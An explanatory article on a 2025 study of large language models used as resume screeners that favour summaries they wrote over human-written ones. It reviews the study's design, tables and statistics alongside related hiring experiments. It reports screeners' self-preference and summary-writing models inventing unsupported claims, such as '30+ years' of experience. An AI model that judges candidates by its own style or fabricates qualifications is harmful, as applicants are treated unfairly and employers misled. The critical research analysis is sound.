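# LLM Resume Screeners and Resumes Written by the Same Model: The Study by Xu, Li and Jiang (2025)

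## What the study asked and how it was built

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang found that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually pick resume summaries they wrote over summaries by human applicants. Some of the models also favored their own summaries over those of other models, but that effect was smaller and varied by model.

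Job applicants use chatbots to polish their resumes, and employers use software, increasingly LLMs, to sort them. Xu and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly 45% of job seekers had used generative AI on their resumes and 51% of companies used AI in recruitment, though the second figure includes any kind of AI at any stage, not just LLMs that read resumes. *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment* (Pappalardo, 2026) studied a simpler screening method, which scores how closely a resume resembles the job posting. A single round of LLM rewriting replaced more than half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20. Xu and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether an applicant gains an advantage when the same model writes and reads the text.

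### LLM-as-a-judge and self-preference

The worry that language models favor their own writing is older than its application to hiring. Researchers who build these models need to compare many answers, and human raters are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a language model as the rater, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. Zheng, Chiang, Sheng and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and found that a strong judge, GPT-4, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. They also found that most judges favored whichever answer came first (position bias), and some favored longer answers even when a shorter one was clearer or more accurate (verbosity bias). They examined whether judges also favor their own answers, which they called "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology, but they had too little data and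 the differences were too small to settle whether this bias existed.

Later studies mostly call this bias self-preference, and they have found it repeatedly. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested newer judges that handle images as well as text and found that they still tended to score their own outputs higher. One proposed explanation is that models can recognize their own writing.

Self-preference in the strict sense means that a model favors its own text over text of equal quality from another source. This is much harder to demonstrate than a model often picking its own text, because a model that writes well may do so when its text is better. A good part of the study's design deals with this difficulty.

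Xu and colleagues also distinguish two forms of self-preference. A model may prefer its own text to a human's or to another model's. When a model picks its own summary over a human one, it could be favoring its own writing or machine writing in general, because its summary is the only machine-written option. Telling these apart requires comparisons between models.

### Publication history

Xu, Li and Jiang posted the first full version of the paper, dated August 29, 2025, as a preprint on arXiv. On October 15, 2025, they published a two-page extended abstract in the proceedings of AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. A copy of the full paper is also among the accepted papers of EAAMO 2025, a conference on algorithms and access to opportunity. The fourth arXiv version dates from June 2026. That month, the Robert H. Smith School of Business, where Xu is a doctoral candidate, still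 called it a working paper in *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (2026).

The headline range for preference over human text changed between versions of the study. The 2025 preprint by Xu and colleagues gave 68% to 88%, the extended abstract gave 68% to 92%, and the June 2026 version gives 67% to 82% for the larger models. Press coverage and later citations may use any of the three.

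### From 2,484 resumes to pairs of summaries

The study used a public dataset of 2,484 anonymized resumes from LiveCareer, a resume-building website. Job seekers wrote them before LLMs came into wide use, so it is reasonable to treat the text as human-written. The resumes span 24 occupational categories, including teachers, chefs, consultants and engineers. Xu and colleagues dropped resumes with an empty or missing summary, which left 2,245.

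The experiment varies only the executive summary, the short paragraph at the top of a resume in which applicants describe themselves. The rest of a resume mostly lists checkable facts such as employers, dates and degrees, and a model rewriting those might invent some. The summary is free-form prose, so its style can vary more.

For each resume, the procedure ran as follows:

1. Xu and colleagues deleted the human summary and left everything else in place.
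2. They gave the remaining text to a language model, told it that it was a skilled resume writer, and asked for a summary of 30 to 80 words in a single sentence.
3. They paired the new summary either with the human one or with another model's summary of the same resume.
4. They showed the two summaries, in random order, to a language model acting as the screener. They told it to pick the stronger candidate on "relevance, skills, and experience" and to answer only "A" or "B".

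The screener received the two summaries but not the resumes they came from or a job description. The instructions mention "a job position" but never name one. The screener could not rate the summaries as equal.

The study is a version of what labor economists call a correspondence experiment. In the best-known example, from 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers made-up resumes that differed only in the applicant's name, and counted the replies. Xu, Li and Jiang varied the author of the resume's summary rather than the applicant's name.

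The study tested nine models. Three are closed models from OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4-turbo. The other six have downloadable weights: Meta's LLaMA 3.3-70B, LLaMA 3.2-3B and LLaMA 3.2-1B, plus Mistral-7B, Qwen 2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3. (The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.) Xu and colleagues included the two smallest LLaMA models to see whether the effect changes with size, and do not suggest that anyone would use them for hiring. Each model judged its own summaries against the human ones. Only GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B also judged their own summaries against each other's. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study provides no direct evidence about the models available to employers and applicants in late 2026.

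Random order deals with position bias. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) describes rearranging the options as a relatively easy remedy. Each author's resumes appear first equally often, although the screener's tendency to favor the first slot is unchanged. A screener that always answered "A" would show no self-preference, so position bias in this design tends to hide an effect rather than create one.

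Length was harder to control. The limit of 30 to 80 words kept the models' summaries close to one another in length and roughly matched the middle half of the human summaries, which had 32 to 84 words. It did not address the human summaries outside that middle half, and the full human range was 3 to 1,216 words. How much this matters depends on the screener. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured verbosity bias in several judges and found that a Llama model favored longer answers while GPT-4o was close to neutral. The format also differed, because the models were told to write one sentence, while the human summaries averaged almost four.

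A more serious problem is that the versions appear to differ in content, although Xu and colleagues say they differ only in how they express the same information. In the paper's own sample, the applicant's human-written summary asks for a customer service job, mentions a friendly attitude and claims skill with "complex network issues". GPT-4o, which never saw that summary, wrote one for the same person that lists a bachelor's degree, fluency in English and Twi, and past work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. A screener that sees only the summaries would find the degree in just one of them. It might pick GPT-4o's version because that version contains more of what the instructions told it to look for.

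The June 2026 version includes a second set-up that addresses much of this objection. Each model was told to revise the human summary for clarity while keeping every claim, adding no new skills or achievements, and staying close to the original length and structure. This is also closer to what many applicants do. The models did not always comply. In the sample revisions, the smallest LLaMA model added "driving business growth", which the applicant never claimed. Still, a preference that persists in this set-up is much harder to attribute to extra facts.

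### What the percentages mean

Nearly every headline number from the study is a gap between two rates, and it is easy to misread. Let p be the share of comparisons in which the screener picks its own summary. Every comparison has exactly one winner, so the other summary wins the remaining 1 − p. The study's first measure, which the paper calls statistical parity and which is easier to think of as the raw gap, is the difference between these shares:

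raw gap = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

A screener that picks its own text half the time has a gap of 0. One that picks it three times in four has a gap of 50 percentage points, and one that never picks it has a gap of −100. To get back from a gap to the share, add 100 and divide by two. **A gap of 82 points therefore means that the screener picked its own text 91% of the time.**

A gap of 82 percentage points means that the screener picked its own summary 91% of the time and the other 9%, or about ten times as often. Xu and colleagues often describe such a gap as "82% more likely", but that phrase would ordinarily mean a split of about 65% to 35%, since 65 is roughly 1.82 times 35. The business school calls the 67% to 82% range "self-preference rates", and readers will naturally take a rate of 67% to mean that the model chose itself in 67% of cases, when the true share is about 83%. Both phrases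 make the effect sound weaker than the one the study measured.

The raw gap doesn't show why the screener chose as it did. The second measure, the adjusted gap, is meant to control for writing quality. Xu and colleagues borrow it from research on algorithmic fairness, where it is called equal opportunity. The adjusted gap is the rate at which the screener picks its own summary when that summary is better, minus the rate at which it picks the other summary when the other is better.

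A screener that always picks the better text scores 100% on both, for a gap of 0, even if its own text is better nine times in ten. A screener that always picks its own text scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, for a gap of 100 points. A screener that often picks the worse text can also have a gap of 0, if it makes that mistake equally often when its own text is better and when the other text is better.

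All this requires knowing which summary is better. Nobody can observe that directly, so Xu and colleagues approached it in two ways.

### Two controls for writing quality

The first control is statistical. Xu and colleagues fitted a conditional logistic regression, a standard model for choices between options, to the 2,245 pairs for each screener. It estimates how much each feature of a summary raises or lowers the odds that the screener picks it:

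log-odds of being picked = β₁ × (screener wrote it) + β₂ × (style features) + β₃ × (similarity to the resume)

The style features come from LIWC, a program that counts words by category. They include length, the share of long words, pronouns, verbs and adjectives, and composite scores for qualities such as analytic tone and confidence. Two other scores measure how well the summary matches the rest of the resume. BERTScore compares meanings, using a language model's numerical representation of the words, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

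The coefficient of interest is β₁. When two summaries match on every measured feature, the other terms cancel and the odds that the screener picks its own are e^β₁. GPT-4o's coefficient against human summaries is 2.305, which gives odds of about ten to one. At those odds, it picks its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%, an adjusted gap of 82 points.

The top of the 2025 range comes from the same conversion. GPT-4o's coefficient in that version was 2.709, which gives odds of fifteen to one, or about 94% against 6%, a gap of 88 points. When the gap drops from 88 to 82 points, the screener's rate of picking the favored resume falls only from 94% to 91%.

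The strength of the regression's evidence depends on how well these features measure quality. Comparing summaries within a pair controls for whatever the two share, such as the candidate's career. Xu and colleagues overstate this when they write that it absorbs "all pair-specific quality differences", because it can't account for differences between the two summaries. The regression controls for those only through the measured features. Two summaries can have the same length, mix of pronouns and verbs, and overlap with the resume, and one can still be clearer. If the model's text has an advantage of this kind, it will be included in β₁ and look like self-preference.

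The other control is human judgment, which does not depend on a list of features. Xu and colleagues recruited 18 annotators through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. The annotators covered six comparisons: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B each against the human summaries, and the three models against one another. Three annotators worked on each comparison, and each judged 30 pairs, for 540 judgments in all. Without knowing who or what had written each summary, they rated both summaries in a pair for clarity, fluency, coherence, conciseness and overall quality, then chose the better one. Xu and colleagues used these choices as the true answer when calculating the adjusted gap.

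Each comparison has only ninety judgments, which the measure splits into pairs where the annotators preferred the screener's text and pairs where they preferred the other text. If they nearly always preferred one side, the rate for the other side is based on only a few cases. Xu and colleagues used bootstrapping to estimate this uncertainty, though the method cannot reduce it. They redrew the data at random 10,000 times and recalculated the gap each time.

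The annotators and the screeners also answered somewhat different questions. Each annotator had a link to the full resume and chose the summary that "more effectively represents the original resume". The screener had to pick the stronger candidate without the full resume, so only the annotators could tell when a summary oversold the applicant and mark it down. Some disagreement is therefore to be expected even if a screener does not favor its own writing.

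## What the models chose between pairs of summaries

### Own text against human text

Eight of the nine models picked their own summary over the human one more than half the time, with raw gaps of 26 to 98 percentage points. GPT-4o had the largest gap, choosing its own summary in 98.8% of pairs. The ninth model, LLaMA 3.2-1B, was the smallest and picked its own summary slightly less than half the time.

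The table gives the gaps in percentage points. "New" summaries are those a model wrote from the rest of the resume. "Revised" summaries come from the June 2026 check, in which each model only polished what the applicant had written.

| Screener | Raw gap, new | Adjusted gap, new | Raw gap, revised | Adjusted gap, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 81.9 | 79.2 | 48.7 |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 96.3 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 68.7 |
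| Qwen 2.5-72B | 95.9 | 78.0 | 79.2 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.5 | 71.6 | 90.9 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.6 | 67.9 | 88.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.0 | 66.9 | 91.2 | 63.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.0 | 28.0 | 50.2 | 25.5 |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | 26.1 | 11.6 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| LLaMA 3.2-1B | −3.2 | −1.4 | −11.0 | −5.9 |

The preference seems to grow with model size. The pattern is clearest in the LLaMA models, which had raw gaps of −3, 26 and 96 points at 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to style that resembles their own. Another possible explanation is that small models are poor judges. LLaMA 3.2-1B's gap near zero is weak evidence that it judges fairly, because a model that answered at random would also split its choices about evenly.

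For the six strongest models, the adjusted gaps for new summaries look only moderately smaller than the raw ones, partly because the scale compresses differences near 100 points. GPT-4o's raw gap of 98 points means odds of about 80 to 1 in favor of its own summary, and its adjusted gap of 82 points means odds of 10 to 1. For GPT-4-turbo, the odds fall from about 28 to 1 to about 5 to 1. The measured features therefore account for a large part of the preference, and the adjusted gap depends heavily on which features the regression includes.

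The headline range moved from 68–88 in the 2025 preprint to 67–82 in the June 2026 version because Xu and colleagues changed the regression. The models' raw choices were the same in both versions, to within rounding. Among the six strongest models, the adjusted gap was one point higher in the preprint for GPT-4-turbo and five to seven points higher for the other five. The source of the 92 in the conference abstract is less clear, because Xu and colleagues gave no breakdown by model there and the figure matches none of the adjusted gaps in the preprint.

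### How well the regression controls for quality

As with the customer service applicant, a model added facts from the rest of the resume in the study's sample from a human resources applicant. The human summary describes HR strategy and work on efficiency programs, but mentions no degree, certificate or length of experience. GPT-4o's summary includes a bachelor's degree and the SHRM-CP, a professional HR certificate.

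The regression corrects for some of this. A summary drawn from the resume will tend to overlap with it more, and the similarity scores measure that overlap. But they don't distinguish an overlap that mentions a degree from one that mentions a routine duty, and that difference may strongly affect which summary a screener chooses.

Some of the extra facts may also be wrong. For the same HR applicant, GPT-4o-mini wrote "over 10 years" of experience, DeepSeek-V3 "over 20 years" and LLaMA 3.3-70B "30+ years". The screener can't check these figures and may favor the summary with the largest one.

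Separating authorship from style is also statistically difficult, especially for the models with the largest gaps. The regression relies on how the screener's choices vary with the style of the two summaries, and there is little variation if the screener almost always makes the same choice. GPT-4o picked the human summary in only 1.2% of pairs, or about 27 of 2,245, and LLaMA 3.3-70B did so in about 43. Human and model summaries also differ predictably in style, such as in the number of sentences, so a preference for that style and a preference for the author would produce nearly the same choices.

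Xu and colleagues' 2025 estimate for GPT-4o was 88 points, but the standard error they reported implies a wide 95% interval of roughly 79 to 93. That interval covers only sampling error, not any differences in quality that the regression misses.

### When the models only revised the applicant's summary

In the revision check, the instructions ruled out extra facts, but the six strongest models still showed raw gaps of 79 to 93 points and adjusted gaps of 47 to 69 points. The adjusted gaps mean that, at equal measured quality, these models picked their own revision over the applicant's original in about 73% to 84% of cases.

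The drop in the adjusted gap from the first set-up varied a lot between models. GPT-4o's gap fell from 82 to 49 points and Qwen 2.5-72B's from 78 to 47, while GPT-4-turbo's fell only from 67 to 63. Extra facts may explain part of the drop, but the two set-ups also differ in style, because a revision stays closer to the human text.

For GPT-4o, the revision result is also more precise. The human text won about 230 pairs instead of 27, so the regression is based on many more human wins. The standard error of the authorship coefficient is 0.047, compared with 0.296 in the 2025 estimate for new summaries, and the 95% interval for the adjusted gap is about 45 to 52 points. As a single number for GPT-4o's preference for its own text over human text, 49 is therefore better than 82.

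Even this smaller gap may partly reflect a real difference in quality, because each model had instructions to make the summary "sound clearer and more polished" and the regression may miss that improvement. The human annotators could have helped check this, but they rated only the new summaries.

The published sample of revisions gives a clue to what the screeners responded to. The applicant's summary opens with "Dedicated, Driven, and Dynamic". GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5-72B kept that phrase, while GPT-4-turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B replaced it with openings such as "Results-driven professional". The three models that kept the phrase have the three smallest adjusted gaps of the six. This is one resume, so the pattern may be a coincidence, but it would fit with the gap growing as the model replaces more of the applicant's wording.

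### The human ratings

In their 2025 preprint, Xu and colleagues reported an adjusted gap of 100 points against human text for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B, the three models that had human ratings. Each model chose its own summary every time, including when the annotators thought the human one was better.

GPT-4o's perfect score adds little to the raw gap, because each comparison had only 30 pairs. GPT-4o picks its own summary 98.8% of the time anyway, so there is about a 70% chance that it would do so in all 30 pairs of a random sample. The useful evidence comes from the pairs where the annotators preferred the human summary, and there may have been only a few. Xu and colleagues acknowledged that the small sample may have influenced the result. The June 2026 version describes the same pattern but omits the figure of 100.

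### Own text against another model's

The three models that also judged their summaries against each other's produced a much less uniform pattern. The results for new summaries, in percentage points, were:

| Screener | Other model | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | 27.7 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −39.1 | −17.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | LLaMA 3.3-70B | 68.5 | 15.5 |
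| LLaMA 3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 | −6.7 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.3-70B | 45.0 | 4.9 |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | GPT-4o | 1.6 | −3.4 |

Only three of the six adjusted gaps are statistically distinguishable from zero. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over those of both other models, and GPT-4o favored DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. LLaMA 3.3-70B showed no clear preference for or against its own summaries.

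DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points, but GPT-4o, comparing the same summaries, favored DeepSeek-V3's by 18. The simplest explanation is that DeepSeek-V3 wrote summaries that both models preferred. This casts doubt on Xu and colleagues' conclusion that DeepSeek-V3 has the strongest and most consistent self-preference of the three models.

Because each pair of models judged the same texts, it is possible to estimate how much self-preference is left once a shared opinion of the texts is taken out. Xu and colleagues do not make this calculation, but their figures allow it. Let q be the number of points by which both models favor DeepSeek-V3's text on its merits, and let s_D and s_G be the self-preference of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Then:

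DeepSeek-V3's gap for its own text = s_D + q

GPT-4o's gap for its own text = s_G − q

average of the two = (s_D + s_G) / 2

Averaging the two models' figures cancels out the merits of their summaries and leaves the models' average self-preference. For DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, this is (12.0 − 17.9) / 2, or about −3 points. The same calculation gives about 9 points for DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B, and about 1 point for GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3-70B. With the raw gaps, the averages for the same three pairs, in that order, are −6, 31 and 23.

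This only works if both models detect the same difference in quality and give it the same weight. That seems plausible for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which agree on whose text is better. It is more doubtful for LLaMA 3.3-70B, because the other two models strongly preferred their own summaries to LLaMA's before any adjustment, while LLaMA had almost no preference. Perhaps the other two favor their own writing, which would make the raw averages of 31 and 23 points real self-preference, or perhaps LLaMA's summaries were worse and LLaMA was less able to detect the difference. A judge from outside the pair could help distinguish these explanations, for example GPT-4o comparing DeepSeek-V3's summaries with LLaMA's, but in the study models only judged pairs that included their own text.

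The same averaging can be tried on the figures from the revision check. LLaMA 3.3-70B favored its own revisions over GPT-4o's by an adjusted 33 points, which Xu and colleagues describe as substantial self-preference. But GPT-4o favored LLaMA's revisions over its own by 25 points and DeepSeek-V3's over its own by 21, and DeepSeek-V3 favored its own over GPT-4o's by 23. All three models therefore favored GPT-4o's revisions least. DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA each favored their own revisions over the other's, by smaller margins of 8.5 and 6.4 points respectively. Average self-preference was about 1 point for the pair of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, 7 for DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA, and 4 for GPT-4o and LLaMA.

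In both set-ups, the adjusted averages are below 10 points, and the largest is for DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA. An average of 9 points means the two models picked their own text about 54 or 55 times in 100.

The human ratings are inconclusive. In 2025, Xu and colleagues reported one statistically significant result from them, a gap of 12.9 points for LLaMA 3.3-70B over GPT-4o, with a 95% interval of 12.4 to 13.4. That interval was far too narrow for 30 pairs, because changing the outcome of one pair shifts a rate by more than three points. In the June 2026 version, the estimate is almost the same, but the interval runs from −21.9 to 47.3, so the data are compatible with a strong preference in either direction. None of the human-rated comparisons between models is statistically significant in that version. A sample this small could easily miss a gap of 10 or even 20 points, so these results don't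 rule out a preference.

### The comparison nobody ran

Each screener compared human summaries only with summaries it had written itself. GPT-4o, for example, never compared human text with DeepSeek-V3's. The large gaps in these comparisons could therefore reflect a preference for model-written text in general.

The existing results suggest that much of the models' preference for their own summaries over human ones is a general preference for LLM-written text. GPT-4o picked its own summary over the human one 99% of the time, but picked DeepSeek-V3's over its own 70% of the time. Unless its choices are inconsistent, it would also pick DeepSeek-V3's summary over the human one nearly every time. LLaMA 3.3-70B picked its own summary over the human one 98% of the time, but over the other two models' summaries only about half the time, so it would probably favor theirs over human text about as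 strongly.

DeepSeek-V3 is the model most likely to have a specific preference for its own writing, but even its preference for its own text over human text seems to be mostly a general preference for LLM-written text. It chose its own text over human text at odds of about 44 to 1, and over LLaMA's at about 5 to 1. If its preferences combine in the simplest way, we can divide the first odds by the second to estimate that it would choose LLaMA's text over human text at about 8 to 1, or 89% of the time.

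These are extrapolations from raw choices, and a model's preferences may not be that consistent. Testing them directly would be easy because the three models have already written a summary for each of the 2,245 resumes. Each model would only have to compare the other two models' summaries with the human ones.

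## What happens to a shortlist: the simulation and other evidence from hiring

### The simulated shortlist

To estimate how a screener's preference between two summaries affects who gets an interview, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations, with 30 runs for each. In every run they drew five candidates and entered each of them twice, once with the human summary and once with a summary written by the screener. They shuffled the ten summaries and told the screener to pick four, in order of preference. They used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B as screeners, one at a time.

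A screener with no preference for its own text would give each kind of summary two of the four places on average. All three models gave their own summaries more than that. Xu and colleagues report that, averaged over the three models, candidates whose summaries the screener had written were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture and automobile work.

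The 95% interval excludes zero in every occupation, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure, but the ranking of occupations is less certain. Each occupation has about 94 usable resumes on average, and 30 runs of five candidates make 150 draws, so many resumes must have appeared more than once. A few unusual summaries could therefore move an occupation up or down the list. Xu and colleagues don't explain why business fields would show a larger effect.

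### Three readings of "60% more likely"

Xu and colleagues do not define the percentage in their text, and the size of the effect depends heavily on what it means. It could be the difference between the two groups' shares of the four places. It could also be the difference between a screener-written summary's chance of selection and a human-written one's, which is how the paper defines the raw gap. Or it could be the ratio of those chances, which is what "60% more likely" ordinarily means. The table shows how many of the four places go to screener-written and human-written summaries under each reading.

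| Reading | Places at 23% (screener-written / human) | Places at 60% (screener-written / human) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in shares of places | 2.5 / 1.5 | 3.2 / 0.8 |
| Difference in chance of selection | 2.6 / 1.4 | 3.5 / 0.5 |
| Ratio | 2.2 / 1.8 | 2.5 / 1.5 |

A split of 2.5 to 1.5 is the weakest result in the range on the first reading and the strongest on the last.

The shortlist figures are probably differences rather than ratios. Xu and colleagues say they computed "self-preference bias" from the shortlists, and everywhere else in the paper that term means a difference between two rates. They also use "more likely" to describe the pairwise gaps, which are in percentage points. If the shortlist figures are differences too, human summaries got less than one place in four in the most affected occupation. It is unclear from the paper's wording which of the two differences they used.

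The pairwise results can't settle the question either. Even a screener that picks its own summary 98% of the time won't necessarily fill the shortlist with its own text. Every candidate is in the pool twice, so a screener that ranked mostly by differences between candidates could shortlist both versions of its top two. Its own summaries would then take only two of the four places, even if it always ranked its own version slightly higher. If it ranked only by authorship, they would take all four. The simulation therefore measures how much authorship counts when the candidates also differ, which the pairwise comparisons could not.

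### What the pool left out

The pool contained no summaries by other models, so the simulation can't show that an applicant gains by using the employer's model rather than a different one. Xu and colleagues nevertheless describe the winners as "candidates using the same LLM as the evaluator". Any chatbot might have given the same advantage over human text. An applicant facing GPT-4o might even have done better with DeepSeek-V3, since GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own in the pairwise test. A pool with summaries by humans and all three models would have tested this.

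The screeners also saw neither full resumes nor a job description. The instructions were to pick the four candidates who were "the best fit for the role", but they didn't specify the role. The screener could judge each candidate only by the summary, and the two summaries of the same person often differed in the facts they included. This weakens Xu and colleagues' argument that the simulation holds quality constant because both summaries describe the same person. They did not report a simulation with the revised summaries, which would have removed much of this difference. They adjusted the pairwise gaps for writing quality, but not the shortlist figures.

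The screener had written half of the resumes in each pool, and how much an applicant gains by using the screener's model depends on that proportion. Suppose ten different people apply for four places, and the screener always ranks its own text first and otherwise chooses at random. If one applicant uses the screener's model, that applicant is certain of a place and the others each have a one-in-three chance. If five use it, each of them has an 80% chance and the others have none. If all ten use it, each has a 40% chance, the same as if no one had used it.

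Real applicant pools may already contain a lot of AI-written text. Barth (2026), in *AI is devaluing resumes, masking identify top talent, research finds*, describes a survey of 998 hiring leaders in which 92% of recruiting leaders called AI-generated resumes commonplace. One of the two organizations behind the survey sells pre-employment tests, so it has an interest in showing that resumes have become unreliable. The figure also measures how many recruiting leaders consider such resumes common, not what share of resumes are AI-generated.

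Xu and colleagues predict that over repeated rounds of hiring, the dominant model's style could become entrenched among applicants, which they call a "lock-in" effect. This is a conjecture, because the simulation had only one round and its applicants could not learn from a rejection or switch models. Lock-in would also require screeners to prefer the dominant model's text to rival models' text, and the pairwise evidence for that is weak. A general preference for LLM-written text would push applicants toward using a chatbot, but not toward any particular one.

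### Does wording outweigh qualifications?

A bias toward certain wording does the most harm when it lets a weaker candidate beat a stronger one. The simulation can't show how often this happens, because nobody knew which of the five candidates was best. Two later experiments used artificial resumes whose correct ranking was known in advance.

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) took 186 real job descriptions and had a model write a resume for each that met exactly the required qualifications. They made weaker versions by removing one to three of those qualifications, and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred ones. Nine models compared the resumes in pairs and could decline to choose. To test for arbitrary choices, Castleman and colleagues also made pairs of equally qualified candidates by rewording a resume and adding details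 that suggested the applicant's race and gender. The right response to these pairs was to decline.

The table gives results for five of the nine models, in percent. Ranges cover resumes written by two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column is for software engineering jobs only.

| Screener | Picked the better candidate, one qualification apart | Picked the better candidate, three apart | Declined to choose between equals |
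|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93 | 99 | 95 |
| GPT-5 | 83–90 | 98–99 | 98 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73 | 91–95 | 90 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59 | 86–97 | 72 |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 44–50 | 76–88 | 96 |

The low figures in the first column mostly reflect models declining to choose. When these models failed to pick the better candidate, they picked the weaker one at most 10% of the time. Across all nine models, accuracy averaged nine percentage points lower on real resumes from an online forum.

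The last column bears most directly on Xu and colleagues' results. In their study, LLaMA 3.3-70B had to choose, and it picked its own summary over the human one in 98% of pairs. In Castleman and colleagues' test, it could decline to choose, and it did so in 96% of pairs of equally qualified candidates with reworded resumes. That test also supplied a job and whole resumes, and the model often declined to choose even when one candidate really was better. Still, the contrast suggests that forced choices can turn a slight preference into a nearly unanimous one. If Xu and colleagues' study had let the screeners call a tie, the gaps it found might have been much smaller.

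Castleman and colleagues also tested whether models judged resumes more accurately when they had written the resumes themselves. When the candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both slightly more accurate on Gemini's resumes, so the models had no general advantage in reading their own text. This does not test self-preference, because the models did not choose between a resume written by one model and a resume written by the other.

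Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, tested whether rewording resumes changes how LLM screeners rank candidates. They invented 102 candidates in 17 occupations, a third of them qualified, a third borderline and a third underqualified. They wrote each resume in five forms: the original bullet points, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one with AI-polished prose, and one with the kind of errors software makes when extracting text from a document. An automatic check removed versions that lost a required fact or added an unsupported skill. Each screener scored every resume separately, and when two candidates were compared, the one with the higher score won.

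Changing the presentation but not the evidence changed 29% to 46% of these decisions, depending on the model. Deciding by coin toss would change about half. The most accurate screener, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored the stronger candidate higher in 78% of pairs but changed 30% of its decisions.

These changes include shifts from a tie to a narrow win as well as reversals. A fifth of the comparisons were between candidates at the same level, where a small change in either score could produce such a shift. The screeners were also small models, with at most 8 billion parameters. One of them, LLaMA 3.2-3B, had shown only a weak preference for its own text in Xu and colleagues' study. Here it gave the stronger candidate the higher score in only 55% of pairs, which supports the suspicion that small models show little self-preference because they are poor judges.

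Chen and Xiao's results also don't show that AI polish helps an applicant, because they compared only candidates whose resumes had the same form, never a polished resume against an unpolished one. In Qwen2.5-7B, the one model for which they give a breakdown, extraction errors changed the most decisions (47%), followed by AI polish (40%), paragraphs (38%) and extra words (25%).

### Large shifts without self-preference

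Two other experiments found large effects that self-preference could not have caused. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (Mao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the same LiveCareer dataset as Xu and colleagues and also changed only the applicant's introductory paragraph. An LLM rewrote this paragraph in several versions for each of 566 resumes, varying the applicant's attitude to AI. Screeners then compared two versions of the same resume, in both orders to cancel out position bias.

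GPT-4o favored a resume version that described practical use of AI over one that didn't mention AI by 81 points, on the same scale as Xu and colleagues' raw gap. For two newer models, Gemini-3-Flash and Claude-4.5-Sonnet, the gaps were 72 and 50 points. An LLM had written both versions, so the gaps came from their content. Some of the preference may be reasonable, because familiarity with AI is useful in many jobs, but Mao and colleagues also found the preference for occupations such as chef. When the screeners compared different candidates instead of two versions of one person's resume, differences in qualifications limited the effect.

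If a single theme can change GPT-4o's choices this much, the facts and themes a model adds to a summary could explain much of that summary's advantage over the human-written one.

The other experiment is Pappalardo's study of resume rewriting. Its screener was a similarity score, which generates no text and so could not favor its own writing. Pappalardo took real resumes and job postings from before ChatGPT, covering eight occupations, and had three open-weight models rewrite the resumes up to ten times under four kinds of instructions. One rewrite replaced more than half of the top five candidates. That is a large change, since picking five at random from the pool of 20 would replace three-quarters of them on average.

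Depending on the conditions, 37% to 74% of the rewritten sentences made claims that the original resume did not support. When Pappalardo removed or replaced that content, nearly all of the apparent improvement in match disappeared, and the resumes looked less alike. However, more than a third of the original top five were still missing from the new top five. Checking facts would therefore protect employers from false claims, but some applicants would still gain or lose a place on the shortlist because of wording alone.

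### Newer models and real employers

None of these experiments repeats Xu and colleagues' test on 2026 models, and none tests a commercial screening product. The closest in date is *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a November audit of four open-weight screeners, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a successor to one of the models in Xu and colleagues' study. Each screener evaluated each of 210 resumes 20 times, because a model's answer can vary for the same input. But GPT-5.6 wrote the baseline resumes, and the audit varied the candidates' qualifications rather than who wrote the text, so it can show whether newer screeners respond to a missing skill but not whether they favor their own writing.

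There is even less evidence from actual hiring. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) reports a field experiment on software that helps job seekers write their resumes. According to Xu and colleagues' summary, the help improved the writing and led to more hires. The experiment measured real hires, but it concerns the benefit of better writing, not of using the same model as the employer. If help with writing makes an applicant's strengths easier to see, an employer who removed the whole advantage of assisted text would lose useful information.

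## Whether self-recognition explains the preference, and what reduces it

### Three explanations

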